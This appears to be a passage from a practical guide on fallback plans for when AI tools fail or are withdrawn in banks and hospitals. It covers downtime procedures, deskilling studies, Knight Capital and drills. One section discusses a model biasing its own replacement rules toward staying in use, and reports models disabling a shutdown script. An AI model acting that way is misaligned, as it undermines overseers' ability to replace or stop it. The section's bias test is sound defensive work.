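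An AI draft may also simply be better. Suppose the alternative is a rushed manager whose rule gets 8% of payments wrong, independently of the AI. The AI-drafted rule gets 5% wrong in normal conditions but shares 40% of the AI's errors. In an outage, the AI-drafted rule is clearly the better choice. If the AI develops a fault that raises its error rate to a, the drafted rule's error rate becomes

0.40a + 0.043(1 − a)

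This reaches 8% when a is about 10%. The AI draft is therefore better until the AI gets about one payment in ten wrong, five times its usual rate. The calculation assumes that the overlap stays at 40%, but a serious fault could raise it. The bank would also need these figures, which it can estimate only by testing both rules.

Tan (2026) argues more generally, in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, that a sound check works on a text or design however it was produced. Tan proposes that engineers decide separately for each unit of work whether AI should take part, what evidence would justify accepting its output, and what happens if that evidence is missing. Depending on the unit, an automatic check or an authorised person decides whether to accept the output, an established tool keeps the job, or AI takes no part.

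Tan tried this on the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing, which had 17 units of work. An AI wrote a program to generate the part's shape, and the program went forward only after passing 23 automatic checks. Later, some of the stress results looked acceptable but had not met an accuracy test that Tan had set beforehand, so Tan did not count them as passes and asked an engineer to judge them.

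A bank can run automatic checks of this kind on a fallback rule. A short program can confirm that every payment falls under exactly one instruction, that no instruction uses the AI's score, and that the rule would not have sent analysts more payments than they could review in last year's busiest hour. These checks work the same way whether an analyst or an AI wrote the rule.

Checks can only compare the rule with written requirements. Tan distinguishes between correctly testing a requirement and writing one that captures what people need. If the bank forgets to require that house purchases go through on time, a rule that holds them overnight will pass every check. Tan also notes that a record of a person's approval does not show that what they approved was right.

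### A model that drafts its own replacement

A model might also draft the rules for replacing it in ways that favour its continued use. The draft could include a narrow trigger for the fallback, an early return to AI control, or a step that depends on the model's own output. Even without any intention to stay in use, a model trained on thousands of documents in which the AI returns after a short outage may write a fallback that assumes the same.

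The evidence for a deliberate version is indirect. In 2025, the research group Palisade Research reported that some OpenAI models, while working through a set of problems, sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut them down, in some runs despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. That differs from drafting a rule for people to read and approve. Gorbett and colleagues cite earlier findings that models acting as judges prefer text they wrote themselves, which is a reason not to let a model approve its own draft.

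An organisation can test for this kind of bias by asking a model to write a fallback for a system built on that same model, then repeating the request with another supplier's model named instead. It should compare several drafts of each, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. A consistently narrower trigger or quicker return to AI in the first set would suggest bias. Whatever the result, people should write the trigger and the conditions for return, since these lines are short and a bias in them would do the most damage.

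### How much of the work to give to AI

AI can help with a fallback in several ways, listed here from least to most risky for the fallback's independence.

| How people use AI | What stays independent | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| People write the rule, then an AI criticises it | The choice of facts, limits and actions | The rule before the AI saw it, each criticism, and why people accepted or rejected it |
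| A different model looks for gaps | The same, with less risk that the critic shares the old AI's blind spots | Each model's name and version, the documents it received, and which gaps it found |
| An AI helps test the rule on past cases | The wording of the rule and the known outcomes | Which cases, where the outcomes came from, and how many errors the rule shares with the old AI |
| An AI drafts the rule, and people rebuild the reasons from sources | Only what people can justify without the AI | The request, the original draft, a source for each line, and every change |

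An analyst and a manager can write a rough rule in half an hour, and they should do so before seeing an AI's suggestions. They can then ask the AI for cases where their rule would give a bad answer. This is safer than asking for an improved version, which could replace their limits with the AI's. For example, the AI might point out that nobody answers the supervisor's phone on a public holiday, which they can check themselves.

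Littlewood, Popov and colleagues show in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* that the value of combining checks depends on how good each one is and how much their findings overlap. Suppose an analyst and an AI each find 60% of the gaps in a rule. If their successes are independent, together they find 84%. But suppose half the gaps are easy and each reviewer finds 90% of them, while the other half are hard and each finds 30%. If their successes are independent within each half, together they find only 75% of all the gaps.

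A model from another supplier, or a weaker open model, may find gaps that the first critic missed. The people writing the rule should look into every plausible gap and give little weight to two models agreeing that the rule is complete. Gorbett and colleagues suggest a way to catch some unreliable answers without knowing the right ones. Staff can ask a model whether the rule holds a particular payment and, in a separate conversation, whether the rule releases it. If the model says yes to both, one of its answers must be wrong. A model that consistently misreads the rule will pass this test, so passing doesn't show that the answers are right.

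The bank can measure the overlap by testing on past cases. An AI can write the program that applies the rule to last year's payments, and an analyst can check it by working through a few payments by hand. The outcomes should come from customers' claims and completed investigations instead of the old AI's labels.

The bank then counts how many of the AI's known errors the rule also makes. Small samples are unreliable here too, so 80 shared errors out of 200 are much better evidence of a 40% overlap than 8 out of 20. Staff should also read the shared errors. If most involve a criminal who has changed an existing payee's account details, adding a line to the rule about such changes may reduce the overlap more than any adjustment to the payment limit. A future fault may still produce errors unlike last year's.

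Sometimes the AI has to draft the rule because nobody has time to write a first version or knows where to begin. Proofreading the draft is not enough, since reviewers tend to miss errors of understanding. Someone who has not seen the AI's explanations should justify each line of the draft using the law, incident reports, staffing records or measurements of how long a task takes.

Suppose the draft rule is to hold first payments over £5,000, but the bank's records show that staff could not check all of them in the busiest hour. The analyst raises the limit to one staff can manage and notes the calculation beside it. If she can't find a reason for a line in the draft, she should either delete it or mark it as a guess and set a date to test it.

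To find missing lines, a colleague who has not read the draft can list the situations the rule has to cover. The colleague and the person checking the draft then compare the list with the draft. If the list includes a house purchase due that afternoon and the draft has nothing about deadlines, they write a line about deadlines themselves.

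## Downtime procedures in hospitals

A hospital can prepare for losing its AI by adapting its *downtime procedure*, the written instructions staff follow until the computers are back. Doctors and nurses use an electronic record to order drugs, read test results and check for allergies, and every hospital loses access to it occasionally.

Two American guides describe hospital downtime procedures in detail. *Contingency Planning* (2025) is one of eight checklists, called the SAFER guides, from ONC, the federal office for health technology. *Hospital Preparedness for Unplanned Information Technology Downtime Events* (2018) is a toolkit from the Center for Disaster Medicine at Massachusetts General Hospital (MGH) in Boston.

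### Declaring a downtime

Hospital computers develop small faults all the time, and most clear up before anyone on a ward notices. The Boston toolkit therefore begins with a small team that includes the IT administrator on call, the nursing supervisor and an emergency department nurse. The team asks ward staff whether the fault is affecting their work. If people outside the IT department need to act, a larger team takes over, with managers from the pharmacy, laboratory, operating rooms and other services. For a major disruption, the hospital activates its emergency plan, as it would for a blizzard. The hospital can go straight to that stage if the failure is bad enough.

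The small team meets if, for example, doctors cannot order treatment or the internal phones stop working. It also meets about any IT failure that makes the nursing supervisor worry about patients' safety, even if she does not know the cause.

ONC recommends a written policy that specifies when to declare a downtime and who leads the clinical and technical sides. A large hospital should also have a backup site that can have the whole record system running within eight hours. ONC's guide advises activating the site before an outage has lasted two hours. A hospital that waits almost two hours to activate a backup that takes eight hours to start could spend nearly ten hours on paper, but the guide's minimum stock of paper forms covers only eight.

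The toolkit favours calling the team early, even if this sometimes turns out to be unnecessary. Staff who hear nothing may delay treatment, hoping the computers will soon be working again.

### Telling the wards

The failure may also disable the usual ways of announcing it. ONC recommends a method that does not rely on the same computers as the electronic health record, which rules out email, websites and internet phones. One option is a call tree on mobile phones, in which each person called then calls several others. If everyone calls four people, three rounds reach 84. But if one of the first four does not answer, the 20 people who depend on that person also miss the message unless the caller takes over that person's list.

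It can be unclear who should write the message telling staff that a system has failed. In its toolkit, the MGH Center for Disaster Medicine gives the example of a failed pharmacy system. IT help desk staff can announce the failure at once but may not know what the wards should do. Senior managers can work out what to do, but the system may be running again before they finish drafting. The center suggests preparing message templates in advance, so that the sender only has to fill in the details.

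### Working from copies and paper

Staff first need to know what the record contained before it failed. ONC recommends that hospitals keep a read-only copy and update it at least hourly. The Boston toolkit describes ward computers that save patients' charts to their own hard drives, for example every 15 minutes.

Even a recent copy can omit something important. Suppose the last update was at 1.15, a nurse gave morphine at 1.50 and the system failed at 2.05. The copy will not show the dose, so the next nurse has to ask before giving more. Staff may also need to know a different password for the copy before the failure.

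Parkview Health, in Indiana, keeps a separate copy of patient records in the cloud, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Parkview Health launches AI-powered backup system for patient records*. Clinicians can open it on a smartphone over the mobile network even when the hospital's own network is down.

During downtime, staff write new orders and notes on paper. The MGH Center for Disaster Medicine warns that many hospitals keep boxes of old forms that look nothing like the current screens, so staff who have just lost their computers must also work out an unfamiliar form. It recommends forms that follow the layout of the screens, kept in a red binder with short instructions and phone numbers. One Boston hospital keeps everything on a cart with a breakable lock, like a resuscitation cart. If the lock is broken, someone has used the cart and it needs restocking.

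Laboratory results normally appear in the electronic record. During a downtime, the laboratory has to phone them through or print them for *runners*, who carry paper between departments. Phone lines get busy, and a form can end up on the wrong desk. CRICO, the malpractice insurer for Harvard's teaching hospitals, advises staff to hand forms over in person and explain them. A nurse who takes a result by phone should write it down with the patient's name and number, then read it back.

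### Checking medicines

The ordering software also checks for allergies, dangerous drug combinations and doses outside the normal range. When orders are written on paper, staff have to do these checks themselves. The MGH Center for Disaster Medicine singles out chemotherapy and children's doses, which depend on weight. A child who weighs 12 kg and needs 15 mg of a drug per kilogram should get 180 mg, but a misplaced decimal point turns this into 1,800 mg.

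CRICO advises colleagues to verify each other's orders and calculations. The second person should do the calculation before seeing the first person's answer, since someone who has seen a wrong answer may repeat the mistake. Checking takes time, so the toolkit suggests that the planning committee tell managers how many extra pharmacists a downtime would require. It also recommends keeping printed reference books on drug doses and interactions.

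### Entering the paper record afterwards

Restoring the computers creates new risks. A drug order placed just before the failure may still look outstanding on the screen, although a nurse has given the drug and recorded it on paper. A second nurse who sees only the screen could give it again. Staff therefore have to transfer the paper record in a set sequence, and the MGH Center for Disaster Medicine recommends a particularly strict procedure for medicines.

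Scanning the forms is quicker than typing them in, but the software that checks for allergies may not be able to read a scanned page. ONC recommends entering orders and similar information as coded data and scanning only the rest. Patients who arrived during the downtime have temporary numbers, which staff must match to permanent records.

Systems also return at different times. The laboratory's computers may be working while the pharmacy's are still down, a period CRICO calls the downtime "twilight". Until the all-clear, clinicians should assume that some colleagues cannot see the whole record. Messages between systems can disappear during a restart without warning to users. ONC says technicians should prevent this by making sure no messages are waiting in the connection before they stop or restart it.

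### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers. Researchers estimated the effect on American hospitals by regularly checking whether the hospitals' internet-facing systems responded. At least 759 hospitals had some disruption, and more than a fifth of the outages involved patient-facing services, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*.

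Given the timing, CrowdStrike is the likely cause of many of these outages, but the checks could not establish why a system had stopped responding. Microsoft's cloud service had a separate failure that began the evening before, and some hospital systems fail on any given day. The checks would also have missed a hospital whose ward computers had crashed but whose website still worked.

The study counted systems, so it cannot show whether treatment was late or anyone died. The length of an outage also doesn't reflect all the extra work it causes. Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, had to rush to update its electronic records after the fault was over, according to Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage*.

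### Deaths during ransomware attacks

In a ransomware attack, criminals lock an organisation out of its computers and demand payment to restore access. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) estimated how attacks between 2016 and 2021 affected deaths in American hospitals, using claims from Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. Attacked hospitals treated 17% to 24% fewer patients in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

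To estimate the effect on deaths, the researchers compared patients who were in hospital when an attack began with patients whose stays had ended in the previous five weeks. Patients who are in hospital on any particular day tend to be sicker, because people with serious illnesses stay longer. The researchers therefore made the same comparison at similar hospitals elsewhere in the state and subtracted the result:

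effect of attack = difference at attacked hospitals − difference at other hospitals

The difference in death rates was 3.95 percentage points at attacked hospitals and 2.77 points at the others, a gap of 1.18 points. After Neprash and colleagues adjusted for patients' age, illness and type of treatment, the effect was 1.27 points, or one extra death for every 79 patients who were in hospital when an attack began. They compare the 1.27 points with an average death rate of 3.74%, so an attack raised deaths by about a third. The effect was 1.40 points when they used hospitals attacked later as the comparison.

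This design gives fairly good evidence about cause. Hospitals do not know when an attack is coming, and these patients had already been admitted, so the hospital could not have changed its patient mix in response. The researchers found no rise in deaths among patients already in neighbouring hospitals, which makes a regional cause such as a wave of infections less likely. Without the two largest attacks, the estimates were 1.15 and 1.26 points, but less precise.

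The result still calls for caution. McGlave and colleagues put the main estimate at 0.77 points in an earlier version of the paper, so the size of the effect depends on choices in the analysis. They also found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days. Attacks may have delayed some discharges, so that people who would have died soon after leaving died in hospital instead. The 30-day measure may also have been too imprecise to show a real effect.

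The study also cannot separate the effect of working on paper from the other effects of an attack, which may disable records, scanners and drug-infusion systems together. In the earlier version of the study, revenue from outpatient imaging fell by 44% in the first week. Nobody has compared death rates between attacked hospitals that had good downtime procedures and those that had bad ones, so the study shows how harmful an attack can be but not how much a procedure helps. Losing one AI tool should do far less damage than an attack that disables several systems.

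Small rural hospitals may fare differently. Of the attacked hospitals, 6.8% were "critical access" hospitals, a category for small rural ones, compared with 20.4% of the comparison group. Neprash is now leading a study of rural hospitals and hospitals that serve many poor patients, according to *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks* (McDill, 2026).

### When only the AI is missing

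If an AI tool fails while the electronic health record still works, the hospital doesn't need its paper forms. Nurses can look up results and enter vital signs as usual, and nobody has to type up paper notes afterwards. The hospital still has to notice the failure, tell the right people, replace the AI's decision and check what happened in the meantime.

A failed AI tool may be harder to notice than a full outage. The Boston toolkit's examples of critical systems are registration, ordering, results and similar functions, so a hospital that copied the list might not call its team for a failed AI. The hospital should add each AI tool that affects urgent care. The toolkit does count a system as down if it "fails to perform as designed", which would include an AI that still produces scores after people have found them to be wrong.

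In its 2018 toolkit, the MGH Center for Disaster Medicine suggests that hospitals report every new computer-based safety tool to the downtime planning committee while the tool is still in development. The committee can then make sure that someone writes and tests a procedure for when the tool is unavailable. The toolkit does not mention AI here, but the reasoning applies equally well to AI tools.

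### Why a silent alert can mislead

Staff may reasonably take it as a good sign when a patient has no deterioration alert. In the invented ward used earlier to choose a threshold, the AI flagged 60 of 400 patients and caught 16 of the 20 who deteriorated. The other four were among the 340 patients without an alert, who therefore had a 1.2% risk each. If the AI is off, none of the 400 patients has an alert, and the risk is 20 in 400, or 5%, which is about four times as high even though the screen looks the same.

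A nurse with one patient cannot tell the two situations apart, but a whole ward provides more of a clue. Suppose that 15% of patients normally show an alert. The chance that none of 24 patients shows one is

0.85²⁴ = 2%

if their conditions are unrelated. Across a hospital with 400 patients, complete silence would practically never happen by chance. A simple program can count alerts and ring the nursing supervisor when there are none. It should also check when the AI last scored each patient, because a failure that affects only one ward would barely change the hospital's total.

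The screen should show that the alert is working, for instance with "Last scored 14:05". If the score is more than an hour old, ordinary software can replace it with "ALERTS OFF". ONC suggests a notice on the login page when a clinical data connection fails, and a hospital could do the same for AI. A nurse who logged in before the failure would miss that notice, so it should also appear where nurses normally look for the alert.

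Someone should also ring the nurse in charge of each ward. The message might be: "Deterioration alerts have been off since 14:05. A blank alert box does not mean a patient is stable. Start the ward card. Next update at 15:00." The nurse in charge then notes the outage on the handover sheet, because staff who arrive at seven in the evening will not have heard the call.

### Three AI tools

Here is how a hospital might plan for losing three different tools. The entries are invented, and each hospital would have to set its own times.

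| | Deterioration alert | Imaging queue | Note-taker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Warns that a patient may be getting worse | Moves scans with a suspected emergency to the top of the radiologist's list | Listens to an appointment and drafts the note |
| Trigger | No new score for an hour, or the nurse in charge doubts the scores | No scan assessed for 30 minutes, or a radiologist doubts the order | The recording sign is missing, or a draft contains something nobody said |
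| Replacement rule | Score every patient now and every four hours | Read scans that the requesting doctor marked urgent, then the rest by time of arrival | Write the diagnosis, drug changes and next step before seeing another patient |
| Owner | Chief nurse | Head of radiology | Lead doctor of the clinic |
| Check afterwards | Review patients who died or went to intensive care | List urgent findings and how long each scan waited | Find missing notes, or check signed notes for false statements |

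The owner keeps the rule up to date and makes sure somebody does the check. The person on duty can start the fallback without asking the owner.

The ward card described earlier replaces the *deterioration alert*. If the electronic record still works, its ordinary software may be able to add up the points from the breathing rate and pulse that nurses enter as usual. This saves most of the time that scoring by hand would take. The hospital should keep the paper card too, because a broken feed of vital signs could disable both the AI and the software.

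If the problem was only an outage, the hospital can run the restored AI on the vital signs from the hours it missed. A nurse should then look at any patient it flags whom the ward had not already checked. If staff had stopped trusting the AI, this would be a poor test, and the reviewer should rely on what happened to the patients.

Staff need to sort the imaging queue as soon as the AI stops. Otherwise, scans the AI had already flagged may stay at the top while new ones join the bottom, and an unflagged emergency could wait behind dozens of routine scans.

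Suppose 40 scans are waiting, four of them show an emergency, and a radiologist reads one every six minutes. If the AI puts those four at the top, the radiologist finishes them within 24 minutes. If the radiologist reads the scans in order of arrival, finishing each emergency takes about two hours on average. If the radiologist starts with ten scans that the requesting doctors marked as urgent, and these include three of the four emergencies, those three are read within an hour. The fourth takes about two and a half hours on average, longer than if nobody had sorted the list.

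That patient's doctor did not suspect an emergency, so a rule based on the doctor's request cannot help. The radiographer who takes the scan sees the image first and can phone the radiologist about anything alarming. British radiographers have done something similar since the 1980s, marking suspicious X-rays with a red dot. Radiographers will miss some emergencies that the AI would have caught, so the department might also bring in a second radiologist when the list exceeds a set length.

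When an AI that ranks scans for radiologists fails, the main harm is delay, since a radiologist reads every scan eventually. The department can measure that delay from the times in its records. If the AI had been ranking scans wrongly, the radiologist should start with the unread scans at the bottom of the AI's list.

The note-taker's failure is easier to notice, provided the doctor looks for the recording sign before the patient starts talking. A doctor who discovers at the end of the appointment that nothing was recorded has to write the note from memory. If writing the note adds five minutes to a 20-minute appointment, a four-hour clinic that normally sees 12 patients has time for only nine. Under the rule, the doctor therefore records the most important facts straight away and leaves the rest until the end of the clinic. The lead doctor also has to decide whether to cancel appointments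 or run late.

If the AI note-taker was faulty, notes that doctors have already signed may list a drug the patient never took, which could mislead the next doctor. A reviewer can start by comparing the drugs in recent notes with the patients' prescriptions, then ring patients about any difference that could matter. This will not catch a symptom that the AI invented or left out, so the reviewer should also ask doctors to reread a sample of notes while they still remember the appointments.

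### Kill switches and safety reports in 2026

In *The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, Bruce (2026) reports that some health systems now design a *kill switch*, a control that turns an AI tool off at once, before they launch the tool. Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health is among the health IT leaders who explained why.

UCHealth, in Colorado, uses AI agents for tasks such as scheduling and administrative documents. The agents have an immediate kill switch and cannot place medical orders, according to Awesome Capital's blog post *kill switches guardrails raging debate* (2026). New agents start in something like shadow mode and gain autonomy only after proving accurate. Staff still sign every order and note, so taking the work back should be easier for them than if an agent had been placing orders alone.

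WakeMed, in North Carolina, tries new tools with small groups of clinicians first. When its chief medical information officer spoke to Becker's Hospital Review for *How do hospitals define ‘safe to deploy’ for AI?*, WakeMed had not yet used any AI that reached patients without a person in between. These examples come from organisations that chose to talk about their safeguards, so they do not show how common such safeguards are.

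Nurses also need to know what to do after a tool is switched off. In *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a white paper from Duke University, Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) recommend that the team introducing a tool prepare both a plan for pausing it and a substitute way of working. Both would then be ready before anyone depends on the tool. They also recommend that the hospital keep a searchable list of all its clinical AI tools, with the person accountable for each. At Duke's health system, every tool has a clinical owner and a model owner.

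The white paper draws on discussions with health systems, developers and regulators. It reports that no organisational practices for keeping patients safe around clinical AI are yet in wide use, and that many health systems lack the expertise to anticipate the risks. The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) advises giving the people who oversee AI real authority to say no. In federal guidance, ONC's *SAFER Guides* (2025) page lists AI as a key addition to the guide on organisational responsibilities, while the contingency guide still concentrates on losing the record system.

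Other recent work covers how to detect AI mistakes. AHRQ, the US government's healthcare-quality research agency, suggests that hospitals add AI categories to their incident reports and give frontline staff a way to flag worrying outputs. It also recommends teaching clinicians when to question a tool and how to intervene. Duke has added an AI flag to its ordinary safety reports, so that an AI specialist joins the review of any flagged event. ECRI, a non-profit patient-safety organisation, has opened its reporting network to AI-related errors and risks (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). A shared network could show that several hospitals have the same fault, even if each has seen it only once.

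These reports would be more useful for designing fallbacks if they also covered harm that occurs while an AI is off. A nurse who reports that a patient deteriorated unnoticed may not think of it as an AI event if no AI was running. The form could ask, "Was a tool you normally use unavailable?" The hospital could then compare the answers with its log of when each tool was off to see whether staff knew about the outage.

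## Drills, lost skills and rules that go stale

A written fallback can decay because people lose the skills it assumes, or because the work changes until the rule no longer fits. Either problem can go unnoticed for years while the AI is running. For example, a hospital may find from its log that nurses knew the deterioration alert was off and started the ward card promptly, but then scored the patients slowly or wrongly.

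### The least practice for the hardest cases

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained how automating a process plant can make its operators' job harder. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people, including taking over when the automatic system fails. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may handle the plant like a beginner. Takeovers also tend to happen when something is wrong, and the operator then needs more skill than usual.

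Knowledge fades too. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no time for this. A fraud analyst who has seen only the payments an AI selected may not know what an ordinary Friday's payments look like, even if they have memorized the fallback card.

Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. A fallback could therefore work for several years after an organisation adopts AI, then fail once the people who did the work without it have left. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or having them practise on a simulator. The most reliable automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because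 their operators get the least practice.

### Colonoscopies without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. From then on, the AI was on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

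| Examinations | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The difference remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

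However, only the days on which AI was used were chosen at random, so the comparison of before and after was not randomised. The centres also became busier after Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, which let them take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload could explain the fall. Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors would lose a skill in three months, but said they might have changed their habits. Budzyń and two co-authors later described the study as a way to generate hypotheses.

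Two other studies found no significant decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Among experienced doctors, 28.3% of examinations found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Among less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last periods.

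The Norwegian result makes a large, lasting loss of skill less likely. Among experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI's removal were between 24% lower and 12% higher than before. The Polish study's best estimate was a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma. But the two studies used different measures, and the experienced Norwegian doctors did no better with the AI, so they may never have relied on it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors who use AI only on some days may look less carefully on the others, and recover once the AI is gone.

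Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, put AI in half the examination rooms at one Japanese centre. Over three years, adenoma detection did not decline in the rooms without AI, but the doctors gained experience during that time, which could have hidden a loss of skill. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

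Organisations therefore have reason to check for lost skills, but they should not assume that every AI causes them. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend recording performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling practice with the AI off. A hospital would need records of about 820 examinations without AI in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, so it would have to combine several doctors' results.

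Some skills are also safe to lose. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, surgeons could deal with many of those complications without opening it. An organisation can list the skills that each line of its fallback card requires and practise those. If a line depends on a rare skill, a simpler instruction may last longer.

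### The argument against fallbacks

Practice costs money, and some engineers would rather avoid fallbacks that need it. Amazon's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* (2019), by the engineer Jacob Gabrielson, explains why the company almost never uses fallbacks in its online services. Gabrielson defines a fallback as a different mechanism for achieving the same result, which includes a written rule that replaces an AI.

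Gabrielson's main example is an outage in about 2001. Amazon had begun showing the shipping speed for every product on its website, and some pages listed 25 or more products. The database that held this information could not keep up with the requests, so each web server kept a local cache of answers. If the cache failed, the server queried the database directly.

This arrangement worked for months. Then all the caches failed at around the same time, and every server queried the database at once. The database locked up, and the whole website went down. Amazon's warehouses worldwide also stopped because they depended on the same database. Without the fallback, the cache failure would only have stopped customers from seeing shipping speeds.

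Testing one failed cache would not have revealed the danger, because the database could handle one server's requests. Gabrielson argues that this is typical, and that a fault in a rarely used fallback can stay hidden for years, by which time its builders have forgotten how the fallback works. A fallback is also usually worse than the ordinary method in some respect, or the organisation would use it all the time, so switching to it adds another problem when something has already gone wrong.

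The bank's payment centres could run into the same trouble. In the earlier example, a small centre without AI sent 30 payments an hour to a large one that had time for 100 more. The large centre could help three small centres, but a fourth would overload it. If the AI failed everywhere, the large centre would also have its own extra work. A drill at a single small centre would reveal neither problem, so the plan would look sound.

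Gabrielson prefers to spend the money on making the ordinary method more reliable, or to run both methods all the time and choose between their answers at random. Greater reliability works well against outages, but it doesn't help when a government bans the supplier or staff stop trusting the model, because it would only keep an unwanted AI running. Gabrielson accepts that some fallbacks are necessary, such as writing flights on a whiteboard when an airport's display boards fail. Amazon uses essential fallbacks as often as possible in normal operation.

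### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, old software that nobody had retested cost the American stockbroker Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. A neglected fallback could fail in the same way, although this software was not AI and Knight had not kept it as a backup. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the events.

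Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the stock market. It included a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg counted the shares it had traded so that it would stop when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, so Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was complete. Knight did not check whether Power Peg still worked after the change.

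In July 2012, Knight installed new code to replace an old function called Power Peg, but a technician missed one of Knight's eight servers and no one checked the work. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When the market opened on 1 August, 212 customer orders reached the missed server and activated Power Peg, which sent millions of orders and traded 397 million shares.

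Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Knight also had no written procedure for such an incident, so its technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading.

In one attempt to fix it, they rolled the software back to an earlier version by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Power Peg was still on those servers, so they began sending unwanted orders as well.

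An organisation whose AI malfunctions may also want to go back to last year's version. That version worked with last year's data and connections, which may have changed since, so the organisation should test it with the current ones before an emergency. Staff also need a way to disconnect the system while they investigate.

### Using the fallback every day

Gabrielson's advice to use a necessary fallback routinely can also work for a written rule. Suppose the bank applies its rule to a randomly chosen 5% of its 10,000 daily payments. At the error rates used earlier, the rule gets 25 of those 500 payments wrong, whereas the AI would get 10 wrong, so the practice causes 15 extra errors a day. But analysts use the rule regularly and discover a wrong phone number or a missing button within days.

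In a hospital, one of the extra errors could be failing to notice that a patient is getting worse. Nurses can instead score some patients by hand before they see the AI's result, then respond if either result is concerning. This takes time but keeps the AI's protection. However, people may try less hard if they know an AI will check the same case. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reading breast scans detected less when they expected AI support.

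Nobody knows how much practice is enough. The Polish doctors were still doing 47% of their colonoscopies without AI when their detection rate fell, while the Japanese centre used AI in half its rooms and saw no decline. The bank should therefore treat 5% as a starting point, track how well analysts do on those payments, and raise the share if their results get worse.

Routine use also doesn't show whether analysts could cope with a full outage. Analysts who check a few payments an hour by hand never face the queue that forms when the AI stops scoring payments altogether. To test that, the bank has to turn the AI off for everyone at a centre.

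### Running a drill

Galletti and Goldman advise bank boards to ask whether exercises under realistic conditions support their confidence in working without AI. A drill at a payment centre could go like this:

1. A manager picks a date at random, including nights and weekends. Only the duty manager, an observer and a technician know about it.
2. The technician stops the AI's scores from reaching anyone except the observer.
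3. The observer records when staff notice, when they start the card and when they have the queue under control.
4. The observer ends the drill if a payment that the AI has flagged as a serious fraud is about to go out, or if the queue passes a limit set beforehand.
5. The technician restores the AI and checks that nothing from the drill is still in use.
6. Staff list what went wrong, and the manager gives each problem an owner and a deadline.

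If staff know the date of a drill, managers may bring in extra people and analysts may read the card the night before. The AI also has to be off for the people taking part, because otherwise they can glance at its score when they are unsure. The technician should switch the model off completely at least once, because another program may depend on it without anyone knowing. While the model is off, the observer needs another way to spot dangerous payments, such as a second team of analysts.

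Managers should set the pass marks before the drill. For the bank, they might be:

| What the observer measures | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Time until somebody starts the card | 15 minutes |
| Time until analysts clear payments faster than they arrive | 75 minutes |
| Payments handled as the card instructs, in a random sample of 50 | At least 48 |
| Payments still waiting at 5 p.m. | None |

The 75-minute limit also means that a drill must start by 1.15 p.m. if wages are to go out by 5 p.m. This assumes the rates used earlier, with 200 payments arriving and 300 checked each hour.

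Drills should vary. Bainbridge pointed out that a simulator cannot reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so operators need to practise general strategies as well as set responses. A manager might arrange for the supervisor's phone to go unanswered, or give analysts plausible but wrong scores to see whether they notice, provided those scores cannot release real payments. Hospital staff can talk through a scenario before trying it on a working ward.

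Drills can do harm if test data stays in use afterwards. In October 2011, Knight tested its disaster recovery over a weekend using test data. One of its trading desks was still using that data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added a check of the test data to its list for future drills, but did not review more widely whether its controls could stop mistaken orders.

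### The 72-hour test

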